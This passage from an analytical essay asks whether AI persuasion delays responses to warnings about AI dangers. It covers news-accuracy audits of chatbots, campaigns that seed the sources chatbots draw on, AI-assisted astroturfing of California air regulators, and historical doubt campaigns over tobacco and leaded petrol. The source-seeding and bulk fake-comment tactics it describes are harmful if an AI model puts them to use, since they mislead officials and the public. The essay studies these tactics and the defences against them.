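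Warnings about AI usually come as text, the form of evidence that denials worked best against. Leaks are the most vulnerable to denial. If an employee gave journalists a document showing that a model had failed a safety test, the company could call it a fabrication, and outsiders could not repeat the test. A regulator with the power to demand the original records could settle the matter, and fact-checking can eliminate a politician's gain from a false denial, but checking would still delay the response. A company can hardly deny a warning that it published itself, as OpenAI did with Astra.

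### Hearing about a warning from a chatbot

More often, people accept that a warning is real and want to know what it means, and some of them ask a chatbot. The Reuters Institute's annual survey found that 7% of people used AI assistants for news in 2025 (Library Learning Space) and 10% in 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) gives a higher British figure from the media regulator Ofcom, though the BBC still dominates.

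The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of the answers such people get. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news in 14 languages. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

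This was the second round of tests, and the assistants had improved somewhat since the BBC's first, published in February 2025. The EBU (2025) hoped to continue testing on a rolling basis but does not seem to have published another round, so these figures describe models that companies have since replaced. More recent audits suggest a subtler problem. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

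Poor sourcing matters especially for warnings, because people judge a warning partly by who issued it. If an assistant credits an outside evaluator's finding to the company that sells the model, readers may take it for advertising. Few would catch the mistake, because only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). At that rate, if 100 people asked about a warning and 45 got a flawed answer, about 34 of those 45 would not open a source, even if everyone who says they click through always did.

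Most errors could make a danger look either bigger or smaller, which adds confusion without favouring delay. Outdated information is more likely to favour delay, because an assistant that relies on it will tend to describe the danger as it stood before the warning. In September 2026, for example, an assistant working from July's articles would have left out the news that an OpenAI model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

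A consistent slant in chatbots' answers would matter more than scattered mistakes, and AI companies have an interest in how chatbots describe AI. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes a warning from Hackenburg and colleagues that AI suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

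There is little evidence on whether chatbots already favour AI or their own makers. The closest result is probably Kauk's finding that models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are about 10%. But estimates about humanity's long-term future may reveal little about how a chatbot would describe its own maker's failed safety test. Researchers could check for favouritism by asking several assistants to summarise the same test result under different company names and comparing the summaries.

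Outsiders can also influence chatbots' answers by changing the sources chatbots use. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes CampSight, a system that helps American candidates track what chatbots say about them. It showed one candidate for a Denver-area transit board that chatbots had almost no information about the race. He then got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the site would list the race. A political consultant quoted in the article recommends appearing on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge store of data that chatbots draw on.

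The Denver candidate's efforts were harmless and probably made the answers more accurate. But few web pages discuss a new warning at first, just as few discuss an obscure local race. A company that disputed the warning could quickly publish its own interpretation in the same places, and chatbots might then repeat it as the general view. It may be harder to keep unreliable sources out of chatbots' answers than to get new ones in. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots passing on material from sanctioned Russian state media.

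Some people may adopt a chatbot's interpretation as their own. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how this could happen. Someone forms a belief because of an AI system's answer and acts on it, which strengthens the belief, and eventually the belief guides their thinking without further help from the AI. Guingrich and colleagues offer a theory and do not measure how common this is, but they note that most users rely on a handful of models, so a single update could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

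The officials who read Japan's secret messages in 1941 only assumed that they all interpreted them the same way. Officials who share an AI assistant might actually interpret a warning the same way, and could quickly agree on the wrong interpretation. They could also agree on a better one than they would have reached alone, since chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy beliefs. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect well-calibrated AI systems to improve collective decisions, but warn that poorly aligned ones could weaken people's skills and cause "epistemic drift".

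### When good arguments stop convincing

AI could also weaken a warning that nobody has denied or misreported. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper from Cambridge, starts from the claims that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and that it may well not be reliably truthful, because of technical difficulties in training. People would then meet many convincing arguments for false conclusions, so finding an argument convincing would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

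Philosophers call this *undercutting defeat*, which means losing the reason for a belief without learning that the belief is false. Someone who discovers that a thermometer reading 20 degrees is broken no longer has grounds to think it is 20 degrees outside, although it may well be.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could affect a warning. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and then reads a convincing report that it is. If people can write a convincing report about 80% of real dangers but only 20% of imaginary ones, the official should raise the estimate to about 31%:

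(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

Now suppose AI can write a convincing report about 95% of real dangers and 90% of imaginary ones. The same report should hardly change the official's mind:

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.10

Nobody has deceived the official, who is right to give the report little weight, but the response will still come late if the danger is real.

The argument applies equally to reassurance, since an official who distrusts convincing reports should also distrust a convincing case that the danger is exaggerated. Distrust would probably still weaken warnings more, because people have to change their minds to accept a warning but can usually accept reassurance and carry on as before.

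Evidence that people can check is much less vulnerable. Suppose the report comes with a demonstration, such as an attack that works while the official watches. If people could stage one for 80% of real dangers but only 1% of imaginary ones, the official's estimate of the chance that the danger is real should rise from 10% to about 90%, however persuasive AI has become. Opposing arguments can also help, as they did in the debates Khan and colleagues ran.

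Experiments so far only partly support the fear of general distrust. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved in a debate were more critical of the arguments. That fits the prediction, but being more critical could also help people tell good arguments from bad. Suspicion doesn't make people immune to persuasion, either, because many participants in the election experiments changed their views even though they knew an AI would try to persuade them.

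Distrust of one claim also seems slow to spread to everything else. Schiff and colleagues found that a politician falsely calling a story fake news did not lower people's trust in the media compared with staying silent, and Grohmann and colleagues found no clear difference compared with apologizing. But both studies tested a single false claim, and years of such claims might have a different effect. Advanced Television reports that trust in news has fallen to 37%, its lowest since 2015, but the fall could have many causes besides AI.

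People who can no longer rely on arguments may rely more on sources they already know. That would favour established experts whom officials trust over a junior tester with a sound warning but no reputation. *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), another philosophical paper on persuasive AI, treats some of the worries about such systems as overblown, but its main concern is that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments" that people draw on to discuss important issues. Greater reliance on familiar sources could worsen this problem.

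### A real leap or hype?

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. People could interpret this as a serious warning that defenders needed a head start, or as hype to promote the company's product.

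Meyer's research helps explain the suspicion, because the company's interest in giving this warning was easy to see. Holding back a product costs a company sales, which makes the warning more credible, but calling the product too dangerous to release is also good publicity. The restriction also made the warning harder to check, because most outsiders could not try the model themselves.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Those who gave the warning and those who called it hype were therefore both partly right, because "hacking ability" covers both skills and the evidence was much stronger for exploiting flaws. On the earlier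 trend, AI would have reached this level by about November 2026 anyway, so those who dismissed the warning were wrong mainly about how soon the danger would arrive.

This outside assessment came about two months after the warning, which would be more than a fifth of a 9-month warning interval. The dispute probably caused a shorter delay here, because Anthropic restricted the model without waiting for anyone to settle it. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

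People seem to have created the whole dispute themselves. A company with a commercial interest issued the warning, outsiders had limited evidence, and the central claim was ambiguous. None of this required AI persuasion, and nobody appears to have shown that a chatbot or an AI-run campaign influenced either side. Some people presumably asked chatbots whether the warning was real, but there seems to be no record of the answers. After the next warning, researchers could ask the main assistants every day whether it is real and later compare the answers with outside reviewers' findings.

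## Has AI been used to block responses to a danger?

People can accept a warning and agree on what it means but still fail to act on it, because the response usually needs somebody's approval and opponents can try to prevent that approval. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which AI persuasion clearly blocked the response to a danger from AI. The closest case concerns air pollution in California, and the company involved denies that it used AI. Other campaigns have been about AI policy itself, but none clearly relied on AI and also had an effect.

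### The vote on gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Gas furnaces and water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which add to the region's smog. The district's staff spent nearly two years preparing two rules that would gradually shift sales towards electric heat pumps.

The rules set targets for heat pumps to reach 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. Households could still have bought gas heaters, though probably at a higher price. The agency expected the rules to save $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times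 investigation, adds that the agency expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new asthma cases.

The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract only a handful of public comments. On 6 June 2025, the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee. By March 2026, the agency had not announced when it would reconsider them.

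The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software for organising messages to officials. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it. Klink recalls in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, that the agency amended the rules halfway through the campaign. Staff then objected that people were commenting on the old version, so CiviClick started again and produced three times as many emails. Klink says the volume "made a massive difference in turning the tide".

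### Who wrote the emails

The emails made agency staff suspicious. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address, although that could be innocent, since a platform may send all its users' messages from one address.

Staff then contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

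News reports often mention the three denials, but the check shows very little about the other emails. The share of the 172 emails that were false could be anywhere from under 2%, if everyone who didn't reply had really written, to about 99%, if none of them had. The agency concluded that it could not judge the whole batch.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the text. CiviClick has advertised itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said in the sponsored interview that the company sent personalised messages instead of form letters, but he later told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that it had not used AI tools in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly skeptical of that denial.

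The campaign could have reached its total without AI or forgery. Clevinger said that CiviClick approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If each email came from a different person, about 4% of those approached took part. That is more than double the 1.7% of voters who answered chatbot texts in the midterm campaign that Tadepalli described, but people in a database of advocates are presumably more willing to write.

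Later accounts have often claimed more than this evidence supports. The reprint's headline calls the comments AI-generated, but the article itself says that nobody knows how the campaign used AI. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter from associations of local governments claiming that "many" people had denied any knowledge of the messages, when three had.

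It is also not known who paid. Klink did not answer when asked, and Clevinger said only that Klink had raised the money. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. This connection is a reason to ask the gas company about the money, but the lobbying firm has more than 100 clients and Klink also runs a separate business.

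### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The agency's spokeswoman could not comment on whether they had.

Both sides had reason to say the emails decided the vote. Klink and CiviClick sell campaigns like this one, and supporters of the rules could point to fake comments to challenge a result they disliked.

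The board might have rejected the rules even if it had received no emails, because it was under other pressure too. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents among them worried about the cost of new appliances. A federal prosecutor had threatened to take the agency to court if it penalised gas appliances, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.

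On the other hand, the vote was close. The rules would have passed by seven votes to five if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way, so the emails could have decided the outcome by influencing only two people.

### Numbers instead of arguments

If the emails worked, it was because there seemed to be so many of them. The board had already heard from businesses and local governments about the cost of heat pumps and the strain on the electricity grid. The 20,000 emails appeared to add evidence that ordinary residents cared.

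*Astroturfing*, named after a brand of artificial grass, means making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous opinion of many citizens. It is persuasion because it changes what officials believe about the public, and it becomes manipulation when the senders are fake. The AI systems that beat champion debaters packed a conversation with facts, but astroturfing requires a different ability, because it can succeed with messages that officials merely count. Testing how well a model argues would therefore not show how useful it is for astroturfing.

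People sent officials fake comments in bulk long before modern AI. A language model can write thousands of letters that make the same request in different words, so they no longer look like copies of a form.

Officials may not notice when an email was written by AI. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent emails on policy issues to about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'. Newer models write much better, so the gap may have closed. The experiment is evidence that AI emails pass as real ones, but not that they change votes. A reply doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and an assistant may send it without thinking about the issue.

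Even genuine emails are a poor measure of public opinion. If 20,000 different residents had each written one, they would be about one in 850 of the people the agency serves. The total looked overwhelming because the board reasonably compared it with the handful of comments it usually gets.

### A request for more study

A smaller campaign near San Francisco shows more directly how such messages can favour delay. The Bay Area's air regulator was considering how to carry out a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The campaign used emails to urge the regulator's board to analyse the cost to households further before enforcing the rule. In spring 2026, staff recommended waiting another year.

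Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 of the emails came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. According to the Sierra Club (2026), the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of the emails used people's names without their consent. One of those people, Anthony Clewis, called the letter in his name a forgery.

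The oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The emails had gone out the year before, so this doesn't establish that Chevron paid for them. As in Los Angeles, nobody has shown how much of the text AI wrote or that the emails caused the recommendation.

Still, the request for another study was clever. Opponents can postpone a rule by convincing officials only that it might be wrong, while defeating it requires convincing them that it is. Such a request also sounds responsible, and sometimes it is. This somewhat supports the premise that persuasion favours delay, at least where a rule needs approval before it takes effect. A company that wanted to delay limits on an AI model could make the same request, and officials would find it hard to refuse if the evidence were as incomplete as it was for Anthropic's Mythos.

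Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura found that no formal investigation of the Los Angeles emails had begun by mid-March, and none seems to have become public since.

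### Campaigns about AI policy

On 15 January 2026, a group of conservative influencers began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that had attracted little attention since its introduction in December. The bill would treat exports of advanced AI chips to American adversaries somewhat like arms sales and let Congress block them. On 14 January, President Trump had formally approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China.

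The posts were very similar. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, an article in a newsletter from an AI watchdog group, found that seven accounts accused the bill of "stripping" Trump of power and that two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two of the posts also shared an odd typing error, a small "l" in place of the capital "I" in "AI", which is more likely to have been copied than made twice independently.

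Many of the claims were also false. Some posts blamed Democrats for the bill, but a Republican had introduced it, and the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, confirmed that it had no Democratic sponsors. Others suggested that the bill would help China get chips.

Several of the influencers had apparently taken part in earlier campaigns by a public relations firm that pays for posts. Nvidia, which opposed the bill, stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. But Model Republic found no proof that anyone had paid for these posts, and it acknowledged that like-minded people might simply have shared a list of talking points. The article came out two days after the first posts, too soon to measure any effect on Congress. David Sacks, who had influence over the policy as the White House's adviser on AI at the time, shared one of the posts with the comment "Correct", though he may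 well have held that view already.

A month later, a similar burst of posts attacked a Florida bill to regulate large data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. According to Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, the posts in both cases appeared within 27 hours.

There is no sign that AI wrote any of this. The typing error suggests that people copied from a shared document, and an AI system could easily have given each influencer a different text. If the organisers had used AI this way, Model Republic would have lost most of its evidence. The campaigns that journalists expose are therefore likely to be the careless ones, so the lack of a proven AI campaign against an AI bill is less reassuring than it seems.

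### A campaign that encouraged alarm

AI companies can sometimes see covert campaigns that outsiders would miss, because they have records of their users' requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns in which people probably in China used ChatGPT. In one, the operators posed as ordinary Americans and had ChatGPT write short comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories about power prices. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients.

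The other campaign criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Accounts that seemed to belong to the same network also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, but OpenAI's models do not appear to have written those posts.

Hardly anyone responded to either campaign. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the six-point scale it had used to rate secret campaigns in 2024. This fits the evidence from the midterm elections that finding an audience is harder than writing the message. But OpenAI can only monitor the use of its own models. It points out that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models that operators can run on their own computers, so a campaign with more readers might have left no record at OpenAI.

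The data-centre campaign fits poorly with the view that persuasion favours delay, because it pushed people towards alarm about AI. If it had succeeded, it might have slowed the construction of data centres and given society slightly more time to prepare for what the next models can do. The operators were presumably trying to hold back an American industry rather than make AI safer, but their motives would not change how much time society had.

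Exposing such a campaign could have the opposite effect. Many Americans are worried about their electricity bills, and OpenAI acknowledges that the operators were exploiting existing concerns. A developer who wants to build a data centre could still cite OpenAI's findings to suggest that local objectors are repeating foreign propaganda. This would resemble the liar's dividend, except that the developer would be using a true discovery about a few fake critics to dismiss many real ones. OpenAI also needs data centres and was itself a target of the second campaign, so it has an interest in how the public sees these critics. That interest is no reason to doubt what OpenAI found in its own records, but officials should be careful about how much they infer from those findings.

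The same could happen to a warning about AI. Suppose people who wanted to restrict a dangerous model used AI to send a regulator thousands of invented letters. If a journalist found out, opponents could present the whole warning as a fraud, even if the test results behind it were sound.

### When there is too much to read

A large number of messages can slow an agency down even if nobody believes them. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) calls this "congested bureaucracy". The effort of writing to an agency used to keep the number of letters low enough for its staff to read. AI removes most of that effort, but many agencies are still legally required to process every message they receive.

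A rough calculation suggests when the number of emails would matter. If reading and recording an email takes two minutes, 20,000 emails take about 670 hours, or nearly 17 weeks of full-time work for one person. Ten people could finish in less than two weeks, which would hardly affect a rule that had already been two years in preparation. A million emails would take one person 16 years and ten people more than a year and a half, so an agency with 12 months' warning could not read them all in time. The known cases so far are much closer to 20,000 emails than to a million.

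The letters can be honest. The Assembly analysis cites Objector, a British service that scans a planning application, looks for grounds to oppose it and writes the letter. Its users are real people with real objections, and some could not have written a good letter alone. But the service could also slow decisions about new housing. Each person has a reason to send more letters, since a louder group is more likely to get attention, and this lengthens the queue for everybody. As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, making AI models safer would not solve this, because every letter could be polite, accurate and within the model's rules.

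Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also argue that if AI weakens institutions, society becomes less able to handle other, more serious AI risks, because safety rules need working institutions to write and enforce them. This argument is very close to the claim about warning intervals. They support it with examples and reasoning, but do not measure how much slower any agency has become.

An agency can use AI to sort the letters too. This would save most of the reading time, but a biased or error-prone system might discard the one letter where an engineer explains that a safeguard doesn't work. Staff would also have to decide how far to trust the AI's summaries, which raises the problem of deference again.

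How much of this applies to a warning about AI depends on the procedure for responding to it. OpenAI did not have to ask for public comments before it restricted Astra. A government agency writing a binding rule for all companies might have to ask for them, and its consultation could be flooded in the same way.

### Checking that commenters are real

California responded with a new law, SB 1159, which state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), bars anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. AI systems also do not count as members of the public under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. People may still use AI to write to officials on their own behalf, as long as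 they do not send far more than an ordinary person would.

The law might not have stopped the campaign in Los Angeles. If CiviClick really used no AI, the ban would not apply, even if some of the names were false. The ban also would not apply if AI wrote every word but the residents had agreed to sign. The section containing the ban includes no penalty.

The law's passage also shows how slowly governments respond. It took 224 days from the bill's introduction to the governor's signature, even though almost nobody in the legislature objected. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate.

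Agencies can also check identities themselves. The Los Angeles agency is considering a system that would require commenters to prove they are human. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes lighter checks, such as asking commenters for a ZIP code or asking about their stake in the matter. But a ZIP code is easy to invent, and the checks that are hardest to fake are also the most intrusive.

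Each extra step required to comment online will deter some people with genuine views, including shift workers, carers and people with disabilities who could not take part if they had to attend a meeting. Some people also have good reasons to hide their names, and California's open-meetings law lets people comment under an alias. The privacy group Oakland Privacy objected to SB 1159 partly because officials could hardly tell real comments from false ones without intruding on the people who sent them. The First Amendment Coalition, which defends free speech, feared that an agency might declare an inconvenient critic to be an AI and ignore the comment.

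Anonymity is especially important for warnings about AI. An employee who knows that their company hid a failed safety test may write to a regulator only if the company cannot find out. A strict identity check could exclude that letter but still admit thousands that a lobbying group had supplied and people had signed with little thought.

Checking a sample would be less intrusive, because everyone outside it could comment as before. The Los Angeles agency's attempt failed because so few people replied, but staff could choose 100 emails at random and keep telephoning the senders until nearly all had answered. They could do this in the weeks before a vote, and it would give the share of false emails to within about 10 percentage points.

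Even a perfect check would confirm only that the senders exist, not that they are typical or care strongly about the issue. A carefully written letter is weaker evidence of concern now that AI can write it. Officials would learn more about public opinion by surveying a random sample of residents than by counting emails, and a survey would be much harder to flood. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend randomly chosen citizen panels for similar reasons. Recruiting and briefing a panel takes time, so a government that wanted a panel's advice on an urgent AI warning would need to have one ready beforehand.

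## How much delay have people caused without AI?

People could have run all the campaigns in the last section without AI, and CiviClick says it used no AI in its own. If interested parties have always managed to delay the response to a danger, AI may add little to the delay. Three older warnings, about smoking, leaded petrol and the ozone layer, give some idea of how long people can delay a response without AI and how much of that delay comes from persuasion.

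### Tobacco, leaded petrol and the ozone layer

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories, concludes that governments ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones. Most of its cases are dangers that turned out to be real after years of inaction, so it can't show how long a typical response takes.

| Danger | First solid warning | Organised opposition | First major response | Gap |
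|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1950 | From 1954 | 1964, official US finding | 14 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | From the 1920s | 1973, US limits | 48 years |
| Ozone damage | 1974 | 1970s and 1980s | 1987, treaty | 13 years |

The last column depends heavily on what counts as a response. The 1964 finding did not impose restrictions on anyone, and the United States did not finish removing lead from petrol until 1995.

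*Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero's chapter in the collection's second volume, lists several studies that had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1940s. Five papers on the dangers of smoking appeared in 1950, and in one of them, nearly all of 647 lung cancer patients were smokers. In 1954, alarmed by further studies and falling sales, the American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton to "manufacture doubt" about the link without denying it. Ten years later, the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

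The industry did much the same when studies began to link second-hand smoke to cancer. At a meeting in 1988, Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in key countries to "keep the controversy alive". Of 180 articles about the research that North American newspapers published from 1981 to 1995, 66% gave readers the impression that scientists still disagreed.

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that a few prominent physicists disputed the evidence on several dangers, including second-hand smoke, the ozone hole and global warming. The title echoes a 1969 memo in which a tobacco executive called doubt "our product". These campaigns support the premise that persuasion favours delay, because the companies could keep selling as long as the question seemed open.

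The companies selling leaded petrol also controlled most of the evidence about it. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how a chemist warned the US Public Health Service about the additive in 1922. General Motors replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that it had no experimental data. After workers making the additive died, the Surgeon General called a conference in 1925. Several leading doctors there argued against selling the additive. The industry answered that the additive was essential to progress and that nobody had shown any harm to the public.

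General Motors also told the public that there was no known alternative to leaded petrol. In 1921, its own chief chemist had driven a car fuelled by petrol mixed with 30% alcohol to an engineers' meeting, and that mixture also prevented engine knock.

An expert committee then found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to fund further research. The government never did, and for the next 40 years the additive's makers funded and ran all the studies. In 1965 an outsider, the geochemist Clair Patterson, reported that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a reduction in 1973. The industry attacked Herbert Needleman, whose research on children's teeth helped establish the harm, so he is hardly a neutral historian, but the dates don't depend on his view of the companies.

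The response to ozone damage was much quicker. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from spray cans in 1978, and governments agreed to limit them in the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

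Powerful industries also opposed controls on CFCs. Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, recalls that scientists' models gave contradictory predictions and that measurements did not yet show the ozone loss the models predicted at middle latitudes. Scientists did not prove that CFCs had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica until March 1988, after governments had signed the treaty.

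### How much of the delay was persuasion?

Persuasion can't explain the first four years of the delay over smoking, because the industry had not yet begun its campaign. Bero's chronology records that the medical establishment "largely doubted and generally ignored" the findings of 1950. The campaign could have caused at most ten of the fourteen years of delay, and even without it, some doctors would probably have stayed doubtful during those ten years.

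Real uncertainty also helped lead's defenders. In 1925, direct evidence showed the additive's benefits, but nobody had measured what years of low exposure did to the public. The companies prolonged this uncertainty by controlling the research rather than by winning an argument. A more persuasive opponent of lead who had no data might not have done much better than the doctors at the conference.

Cost mattered at least as much. The Oxford Lead Symposium says catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes, were the main political reason the United States removed lead from petrol. Lead ruins the converters, and carmakers needed them to comply with a 1970 law on air pollution. Needleman recalled a dinner at which a DuPont employee said the company's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so developing a safer additive would not be profitable. Needleman came to see the whole scientific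 debate as a "shadow play". If he was right, better arguments about health might not have changed the company's decision, although they could have changed the government's.

Slow institutions delayed the response even after officials had decided to act. The makers of the additive sued over the EPA's 1973 rule, and one court set it aside before an appeal court restored it in 1976. In Scotland, alcohol companies also challenged a minimum price for alcohol in court, which delayed it by six years, according to Brook (2024) in *CDoH Essentials*.

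Comparing Germany with Britain comes closest to isolating the effect of an industry with a stake in the outcome. In 1971 both governments decided to reduce the lead in petrol after receiving scientific advice. Germany reached a limit of 0.15 grams per litre in 1976, while Britain only decided to adopt that limit in 1981. Needleman and Gee's chapter suggests a possible link between Britain's delay and Europe's largest lead additive factory, which was in Britain.

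If that industry's influence accounts for the whole difference, it at least doubled the time the response took. This is a high estimate of the effect of persuasion, since a government may protect a large factory to keep jobs and exports without doubting the science.

### Millions of fake comments

In 2017, before modern language models existed, the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), asked the public about its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

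The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Government Technology reports that a 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million, which opposed the repeal. One teenager with some software could therefore already run a campaign on this scale.

There is little sign that the comments changed the decision. The commission's chairman had proposed the repeal himself, and Fierce Network's *NY AG accuses broadband companies of fueling fake net neutrality comments* quotes the industry as hoping to give him "volume and intellectual cover". The commission still voted about seven months after formally proposing the repeal. Reading 22 million comments at two minutes each would take one person more than 350 years of full-time work, so the staff can't have read every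 one.

The EPA had more trouble with far fewer letters when it assessed second-hand smoke in the early 1990s. It received 107 submissions on a draft, and 69 of them called the draft's conclusions invalid. People connected to the tobacco industry sent 49 of those 69. Bero writes that the industry's criticism "considerably delayed" the assessment, but doesn't estimate by how long. Some of the criticism was valid, and the EPA improved the report in response.

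Forty-nine submissions could slow an agency because they raised scientific objections that its staff had to work through. An organisation that wants delay may therefore gain more from using AI to write detailed technical objections than from using it to write millions of short comments. AI could produce hundreds of objections to a safety test, some of them sound, at a price a small company could afford.

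### Does AI make persuasion cheaper?

In their 2025 study of how campaigns reach voters, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaigning. (The upper figure is $75 in the published version, which Simon cites.) The comparison depends on their assumptions about what would happen outside a survey.

In their first experiment, both a chatbot and a video of a human speaker raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. Twelve experts then estimated how much of a video's effect would remain if people saw it as an ordinary YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. At 5 cents a view, this gives:

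$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would remain. They tried three ways of finding people to talk to it:

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| A website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

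If we use the experts' median answer instead of their lowest, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would cost roughly seven to ten times as much. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people who came from Meta engaged with it less than the survey participants did.

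The estimate also uses models from 2024 and early 2025, which were no more persuasive than the videos. A newer model might have twice the lasting effect, which would halve the cost. Cheaper computing would hardly reduce the cost, because running the model took only about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all the rest of the money went on getting people to talk to it.

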